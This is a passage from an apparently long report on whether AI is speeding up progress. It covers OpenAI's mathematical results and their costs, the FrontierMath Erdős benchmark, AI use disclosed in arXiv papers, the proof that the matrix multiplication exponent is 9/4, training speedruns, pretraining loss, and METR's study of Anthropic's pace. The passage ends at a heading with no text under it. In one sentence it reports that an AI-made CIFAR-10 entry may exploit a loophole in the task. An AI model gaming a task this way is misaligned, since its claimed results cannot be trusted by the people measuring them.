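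Some results also depend on others in the same release. In one 62-page paper, the model argues that no computer program can always tell whether equations such as y² = x³ − 2 have a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other new results that nobody had yet confirmed, and an error in either would undermine it.

A Lean proof rules out errors of logic, but at the time of the analysis nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies, and it was small for the release's best-known result, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the critical strip, and its formal version is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

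OpenAI says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The true figure may be higher, since a model could well spend longer on a problem it fails to solve. The average also excludes a few results that OpenAI obtained without its standard procedure, including the work on the zeta function.

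The human contribution is harder to assess. OpenAI told Scientific American that one agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. But the company published the prompts for only ten results, and Sutherland advised treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### Tao's objections and a controlled test

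The October release was more open than most earlier announcements. Two months before it, Tao (2026) had complained in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most evidence on AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this complaint into four objections and add a fifth.

First, companies announce successes and not failures. When OpenAI announced ten results from its then-unreleased model Astra on 1 August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

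Second, the total cost and the number of attempts are often unknown. Third, people may have guided the model. OpenAI acknowledged that in an earlier test of AI on research problems, it submitted the best of a few attempts for some problems, as judged by people.

Fourth, part of the answer may already have been in the literature. OpenAI initially said the ten August problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts then found that two of the most exciting solutions used recent published ideas without properly citing them. Fifth, Epoch AI objects that nobody gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear which model is best or when AI could first solve a given problem.

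Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom designed the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős to meet these objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems in August 2026, before any model attempted them as part of the test. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model has settled the exact original statement, without changing a definition or assuming the answer.

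Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's full run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, including the failures.

Astra solved three more of the conjectures when Epoch AI let it try again with larger budgets and other settings. These included the oldest, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n, and the best construction people had found brought it down to about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

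The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three, so a single attempt understates what the model can do. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

This test answers the first three objections and the fifth. It only partly answers the fourth, because a model cannot copy a full solution to an open problem but may still combine published ideas, as people do. The score may also underestimate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before writing it in Lean. The problems reflect the tastes of two people, Erdős and Bloom, and seven of the 68 concern the same kind of set.

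AI systems have had higher success rates on other tests. The First Proof project used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had never published. Thirty expert referees judged the answers without knowing who had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave an answer that passed. The problems had short proofs, which made them easier than most of Bloom's.

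In a second Epoch AI collection, which covers more of mathematics, results vary with the importance of the problem. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of the collection's 49 open problems and people working with AI had solved five more, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten are 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". *Calabi-Yau at 50* also claims that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with ten solved out of 49.

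### Lists, papers and disclosures

These tests are too new to show how fast mathematicians were solving problems before AI, but older lists can. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for the coming century, including the Riemann hypothesis. So few of them were still open by 2025 that the list could hardly show a change of pace.

Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems is more useful because he chose them long before anyone could know which ones AI would solve. By 2025 people had fully solved about three of them, including the original Poincaré conjecture. Work with AI settled three more between July and November 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. At the earlier rate of roughly one every nine years, these would have taken about 28 years. This estimate is crude because it rests on only three earlier solutions.

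A longer list, such as the 100 open problems collected by Ben Green of Oxford, is better for measuring how fast problems are being solved, because a few lucky successes affect the result less. But lists need upkeep. In October 2026, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a new collection, reported that it had removed one problem because the answer was already in the literature, and had reclassified four problems listed as open because they had been solved that year.

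Counts of papers show changes sooner. Jin and colleagues had an AI model read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the website arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and record what authors disclosed about their use of AI. They counted use as "substantive" if AI contributed to the mathematics, not just the writing or the code, for example by constructing part of a proof.

| 2026 | All papers | Disclosing any AI use | Disclosing substantive use |
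|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

The monthly total rose by 1,199 papers, or 23%, between March and July. Papers that disclosed AI use rose by 711, equal to about 60% of that increase, and those that disclosed substantive use rose by 397. These figures do not show that AI caused 60% of the growth, because many of the authors would have written a paper anyway, others may have used AI without disclosing it, and five months is too short to separate a trend from the usual seasonal pattern.

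The growing share of disclosures has a similar weakness. Mathematicians were under increasing pressure in 2026 to disclose their use of AI, partly from the Leiden Declaration, a public statement calling for transparency. Some of the rise may come from more honest reporting, but a tenfold increase in substantive use within six months is probably too large for that to be the main cause.

AI use also varied greatly between fields. Authors disclosed substantive use in 13% of papers in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics, the study of arrangements and counting, but only about 2% in numerical analysis. This fits the idea that AI can contribute to some parts of a subject much more easily than others, although disclosure customs may also differ.

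The papers with substantive use of AI named 717 open problems and reported fully resolving 510 of them. This 71% does not measure AI's success rate, because people seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress. Jin and colleagues also did not check whether the solutions were correct.

Of these indicators, the fixed lists are the best evidence that mathematics has broken from its past trend. Work on the Smale problems and the zeros of the zeta function made decades or more of progress within months, in several bursts from successive models. METR's August comparison of the pace of discovery across fields found only a moderate acceleration in mathematics, but it came before the October release and the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

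### Do solved problems measure progress?

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but they objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, which they considered harmful to mathematics. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September.

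The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of better understanding, because mathematicians could rarely do it without developing new ideas, which others then simplified, taught and applied elsewhere. If a machine can produce the solution alone, the problem may be solved without that gain in understanding.

Tao, who signed the statement, had described the mechanism in his August essay. He invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up the first two. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the hardest to speed up, and he expects proofs to pile up between verification and that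 stage. Bloom's website already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is its one proper goal. He sees mathematicians as lying along a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers himself, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and so regard a solved problem as progress in itself.

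Two more replies appeared on the website Proofs and Prompts. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully understood, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have examined academia itself. He writes that universities and journals spent decades rewarding the number of papers, and that it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

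Nguyen's argument is strongest where a field only needs to know that a statement is true. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and these became unconditional as soon as the proof passed its checks, whether or not anyone understood it. The argument is weaker for problems that mattered mainly because people expected to learn something from the solution. For those, a better indicator is whether later work uses the result. Later work used the unit distance result within weeks, but most of the others are too recent to judge.

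Even a perfect record of solving problems would not cover all of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests whether AI can answer questions, not whether it can ask them, which Erdős was equally famous for. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that coming up with the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it.

AI is also changing which problems people attempt. Noga Alon of Princeton has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," Alon told Quanta Magazine. If many others do the same, people will solve fewer problems without AI, and the number solved with AI will overstate how much mathematics as a whole has sped up.

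## Matrix multiplication and other algorithms

Even a famous conjecture has few data points in its history, because it is either open or settled. The record for an algorithm, the step-by-step method a computer follows, is usually a number that can improve a little at a time, so researchers can measure both a plateau and the jump that ended it. The clearest example is matrix multiplication, whose record hardly moved between 1990 and August 2026. By late November, AI had found the exact answer.

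### The exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw graphics, run simulations and train AI models. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns gives a third of the same size. The school method calculates each of its n² entries as a sum of n products, which takes n³ multiplications in total. Other methods need fewer. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that methods can approach arbitrarily closely. ω can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries.

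In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). The trick is to multiply sums and reuse the results. If the top row of the first matrix is (a, b) and the right-hand column of the second is (f, h), the top-right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen calculates it as

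a × (f − h) + (a + b) × h

This still takes two multiplications, but each product is also used to compute another entry, so seven products are enough for all four entries.

The saving grows with matrix size because the entries of a 2×2 matrix can themselves be matrices, so the method can be repeated at every level. Two 4×4 matrices take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion. Doubling n requires seven times as many multiplications, so the exponent is log₂7, or about 2.8074. Strassen's method needs more additions than the school method, but they don't affect the exponent.

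| Record | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 7 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

### Forty years of one method

According to *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), every improvement to the bound on this exponent in the 40 years before August 2026 came from the "laser method". The method starts with a small formula that efficiently computes several overlapping products, combines many copies of it, and sets some variables to zero so that separate matrix products remain. In 2015, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall showed that even broad generalisations of the method could not bring the bound below about 2.308.

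In August 2026, METR examined the record of improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent and found no acceleration. The six improvements after 2010 lowered the exponent by only 0.0024 in total, and humans proved all six.

On 17 August, Dupont and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and three American universities, lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They used the laser method, which turns the search for a better exponent into a large optimisation problem. They expanded it from about 25,000 variables to 7 million. Newer optimisation techniques produced about 60% of the gain. The rest came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and automatic tests select the best versions.

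The total gain was 0.00016, or a little over a year of progress at the 1990–2024 pace. About two years had passed since the previous record, so even with AI's help, the field was slightly behind its old trend.

### How polynomials broke the record

OpenAI's unreleased model took a different approach. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) lists two OpenAI papers. The first, dated 24 September, brought the exponent below 2.258, and the second, dated 2 October, reached 9/4, or 2.25. The second paper was part of the large release that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

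Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the proof relies on the fact that multiplying polynomials takes relatively few multiplications. By the school method, multiplying two polynomials with 10 coefficients each takes 100 multiplications. But the product has only 19 coefficients, so a computer can evaluate both polynomials at 19 points, multiply the 19 pairs of values, and reconstruct the product from the results. The other steps only multiply by fixed numbers, which doesn't count towards the exponent. In general, two polynomials with *a* coefficients each need 2*a* − 1 multiplications instead of *a*².

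Multiplying a polynomial by a number is the simplest polynomial multiplication. It is also the simplest matrix multiplication, since a polynomial's coefficients form a row of numbers. OpenAI's model found ways to break large polynomial multiplications into smaller ones until only simple cases like this remain, and then to combine those cases into the multiplication of large square matrices. In one step, a single multiplication by a long polynomial replaces three multiplications by shorter polynomials.

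Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, reduce the end of the argument to a short comparison. If the exponent is ω, then r multiplications are enough for matrices with about r^(1/ω) rows, which would take r^(3/ω) multiplications by the school method. So r multiplications can replace at most about r^(3/ω) school ones. Multiplying two polynomials of length a takes 2a − 1 multiplications and, by the steps above, replaces at least a^(4/3) school ones. Therefore

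a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

This has to hold however large a is, which is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, or ω ≤ 9/4.

OpenAI's proof showed that such fast methods exist without constructing one. The computer scientist Rafael Pass constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). The paper starts from OpenAI's three-for-one step but replaces the abstract theory in the rest of the proof with explicit formulas. In this version, c multiplications produce c + 2 polynomial products. The inputs are differences between neighbouring polynomials, so when Pass shifts and adds the results, the middle terms cancel. The first and last products remain, and the gap between them has room for part of another product.

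Repeating this many times gives a formula like Strassen's for much larger blocks, with an exponent as close as one likes to

1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

At c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

Pass's proof confirms the bound but is not a separate discovery, because it borrows OpenAI's key step. Doğan and colleagues list six other papers that simplified or extended the result by 9 November, and wrote their own formal proof in Lean. Few of the year's AI results have been checked so thoroughly by outsiders.

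### Why no method can do better

Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof cannot give an exponent below 9/4. That left open whether some other approach could, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best lower bounds were only multiples of n², such as 2.5 × n², which are compatible with an exponent of 2.

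On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof by its model that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The argument concerns a seemingly unrelated task, checking whether all the items in a list are different. One way to do this is to sort the list and compare neighbours, which the proof represents as a network of small parts that each handle at most three bits. A multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into a smaller one, repeatedly. Enough rounds of compression would take the networks below a minimum size established elsewhere in the proof, so no such method exists.

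The formal version proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that three proof checkers accepted it for algorithms that do not use division, and that OpenAI's Lean proof also covers those that do. The result rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in a September preprint.

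A related bound for particular sizes, which OpenAI has not formalised, is that multiplying two n×n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. This bound is weak for small matrices. For 2×2 matrices it gives a minimum of three, but the true minimum is seven.

Computer scientists were surprised less by the value of the lower bound than by the fact that anyone could prove one. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

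The part of the proof about lists may matter more than the exponent. It implies that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list. Researchers had looked for such a bound since the early 1970s. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the result while reading the paper, and OpenAI had not announced it. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks it could be more important than everything OpenAI's models had solved before.

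### A jump of 4 years or 990

Between 2024 and October 2026 the exponent fell from 2.3713 to 2.25, a drop of 0.1213. The table uses AI Impacts' formula with that drop and an elapsed time of two years.

| Period that sets the past rate | Fall per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | about 990 years |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | about 13 years |
| 1969–1990 | 0.021 | about 4 years |

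By AI Impacts' thresholds, the same event is a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none at all. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Before November, a forecaster might have assumed that the record was approaching 2 and that the remaining distance was shrinking by a fixed percentage each year. The 1969–2024 baseline then gives about 26 years instead of 13.

The figure of 990 years is so large mostly because earlier progress had nearly stalled, so almost any real gain would equal decades or centuries of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI's model had reached only 2.36, a gain less than a tenth as large, the same baseline would still have given about 90 years.

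Now that the exact answer is known, progress is better measured by how much of the gap to it has been closed. In 1990 the record was 0.1255 above the true value. Researchers closed about 3% of that gap over the next 36 years, including AlphaEvolve's contribution, and OpenAI's model closed the rest within weeks.

This jump is also unusually easy to attribute to AI. Dupont's team, which included earlier record-setters Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, worked on the same problem in the same year with a different AI tool. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent about 750 times as much as they did. More money or general improvement in the field would not easily explain such a difference.

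The plateau seems to have been due more to the method than to the problem. Doğan and colleagues applied one new inequality from their version of the proof to a formula that Strassen published in 1987. A few lines of algebra give an exponent of 2.3211, lower than the laser method ever reached. So an important idea had been within reach for decades, as CRISPR had been, although in this case many specialists were looking. Where a field has settled on one approach, AI may achieve more by trying another than by refining the usual one, as it did with AlphaEvolve.

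The exponent can no longer serve as an indicator, because its exact value is known and can't be improved. It will never show whether AI caused a one-time improvement or a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Other theoretical records are some evidence of a wider burst. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N × log N steps for N samples, and nobody had improved on that growth rate since the 1960s. OpenAI's model improved it very slightly in October, then reduced it to roughly N × √(log N) in November and proved that this is essentially the limit. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a selection of the October papers, also lists a method for multiplying large whole numbers in fewer than n × log n steps.

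### What the new exponent does for computers

None of this makes computers faster. Even before 2026, the algorithms with the lowest exponents were of purely theoretical interest, since they beat methods like Strassen's only for extremely large matrices (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that it has a constant factor, which the exponent doesn't reflect, so large that it cancels any saving in practice. Without that factor, lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would make multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows about three times as fast.

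Researchers who want practical gains usually look for savings on matrices of particular sizes. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This was the first improvement on Strassen's count for such matrices in 56 years. Applied level by level to matrices with 1,024 rows, the new method takes about 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than Strassen's. Its exponent, about 2.79, is still far above the lowest known.

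The best general methods for multiplying 3×3 matrices still take 23 multiplications. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of these methods and cites an October proof that no method can use fewer than 21. The minimum for 3×3 matrices is still unknown, although the problem for infinitely large matrices is solved.

AlphaEvolve has also sped up computing in practice. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in the company's Gemini models. This made the calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

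### Practical records in August 2026

METR also collected records of how well working software performs. Two involve mixed-integer programming, the search for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. One of these is for Gurobi, a commercial program that solves such problems, and the other is for MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. Others involve Stockfish, a free chess program, and the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia text into as little space as possible.

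| Record | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gurobi | Yearly speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Many improved solutions, but most came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Hutter Prize | No new record since October 2023 |

None of these was improving faster than before, and AI had visibly contributed almost nothing. The four Gurobi releases together made the program about 1.4 times as fast, while some programs of this kind once roughly doubled in speed every year. Chess programs were still improving, since a gain of fifty rating points means scoring about 57% against the previous year's Stockfish. But Stockfish's developers credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster and set no rating record.

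These figures predate the models behind the autumn's theoretical results. METR had grouped the matrix multiplication exponent with the practical records, and in August the exponent looked just as flat as they did.

### Four explanations for the difference

These records offer a way to test METR's four possible explanations for uneven acceleration: data quality, secrecy, spending and difficulty for AI.

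Data quality explains little here. Stockfish has an excellent record because testers play every version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Gurobi's record is less informative because it gains only one data point a year, so by August it could not have shown a change in 2026. But the record for the matrix multiplication exponent was very clean, and it was flat because nobody had yet made the discovery.

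Secrecy doesn't explain the practical records well, because nobody has much reason to hide improvements to a free chess program like Stockfish, and Gurobi's makers want customers to know when it gets faster. Limited access to the best models may matter more. OpenAI had not released the model that found the new exponent, so Stockfish's developers could not have used it.

Spending may explain part of the difference. No Hutter Prize entry credits a language model with writing its program, so perhaps few people have tried using one. The exponent may have been cheap to improve, like the average result in the October release. The lower bound took longer, as OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had worked on it since the October release, which would be up to seven weeks.

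Other evidence on how spending affects results is mixed. In January 2026 one team improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model at trivial cost. In contests to train small models quickly, people have spent heavily on AI, but the results so far are modest.

The difficulty of the work for AI best explains these records. Lowering the matrix multiplication exponent takes one good argument, which a computer can check. A mature chess program improves through many small changes, each of which has to be tested over thousands of games. Gurobi likewise has to get faster across many different problems. An AI system that is unusually good at finding a decisive argument would have less of an advantage in improving chess programs or Gurobi.

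A problem's difficulty for AI also depends on the model, and work on the exponent went from flat progress to a solution within about three months. The practical records could improve just as suddenly once their developers have access to stronger systems. If Stockfish still gains only about 50 points a year after that, the nature of the work is more likely to be the obstacle.

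## AI research itself

Forecasters watch AI research more closely than any other field because it produces better AI. Better models can be used in drug development, mathematics and further AI research. If AI sped up its own development, progress in other fields would soon speed up too.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. People did nearly all of the work behind that progress, so the sign of AI's influence would be a lasting increase in the pace, rather than fast progress alone.

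### Two speed contests

In the nanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, over 82 records. In its August 2026 note on discoveries, METR counted five contributions credited to AI, or about 6% of the records if all five are among the 82. These contributions account for a fairly small share of the time saved.

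It is hard to tell whether progress in the contest has sped up. Much of the progress in 2024 came from catching up with techniques already in use elsewhere. Progress then nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and has been regular since. METR thinks people may have used AI since August without saying so.

The CIFAR-10 contest is to train a program on a single chip, as quickly as possible, to recognise 94% of the pictures in a standard test. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, to roughly two seconds. The organisers have not acknowledged a later claimed time of 1.83 seconds. That entry was also made with AI and may exploit a loophole in the task. Neither gain is unusually large compared with earlier ones in the contest.

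METR also ran a controlled test on nanoGPT. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. AI was cheaper than human work only for budgets of up to $3,300, and some models were never cheaper.

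Stronger models have come out since. The contests are also imperfect guides to research at the leading companies. 4o4-ai, a website that summarises AI research posts, lists several reasons: the models may have read the winning ideas during training, failed attempts leave no record, and a trick that works on a tiny model may not work on a huge one. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, since Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. So the contests show AI taking part in AI research, but they don't clearly show it speeding that research up. Better evidence has to come from inside the companies.

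### The fall in pretraining loss

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a first stage in which they practise predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly they predict:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the loss of its models since 2022 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began producing major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76 (47%).

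*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of these data, fitted one straight line up to February 2026 and another from then on. Loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 on the second, about seven times as fast.

Scaling laws give reason to expect a slowdown. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, so each tenfold increase cuts it by the same percentage. If that percentage were 10, loss would drop from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, with each drop smaller than the last. Part of any text is also unpredictable, so loss should fall even more slowly as it nears a minimum whose value nobody knows.

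The factor of seven is so large in large part because the baseline was slow, as was the case with the 990-year jump in matrix multiplication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The whole fall to 0.76 averages a little over 0.04 a year across the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, less than a third of the recent pace.

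This pattern may have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply computing power that it previously couldn't use well. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and it should flatten. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only to a smaller extent, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

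The measurement is open to question. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, progress before 2026 looks slower than it was. The sample of code is also small.

A bigger problem is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and made this objection. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures, which set loss beside AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

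| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, and the model with the lowest loss was not the most capable. The loss curve therefore looks flat from 2023 to 2025, even though models were improving rapidly by other means. The curve is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up in 2026, but weak evidence that AI research as a whole sped up sevenfold.

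### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An index like AECI covers both stages of training. METR used it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study so far of a company's pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

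| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the record looks more like a lasting change in pace.

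According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's study of AI capabilities gives some support to the first concern. Its only measure that showed no acceleration allowed models just five attempts at each program and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

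METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2, so AI's help made research about 1.7 times as fast.

METR is confident that training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not start growing faster. For hiring alone to double the pace, the number of effective researchers would have had to double on top of its usual growth, or more than double if the new researchers duplicated one another's work. METR's estimate leaves 20% for hiring and all other causes combined.

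A better training method is harder to rule out. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of posts begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models had their own roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such break then, but a similar one appeared in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain later. The blogger also points out that the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice.

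This objection fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR explains the gap differently, suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI's share has grown since. The shape of the curve cannot show how much AI contributed, because a new training method would also make it steeper, and most of the evidence that might show this is secret.

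### Tasks automated and time saved

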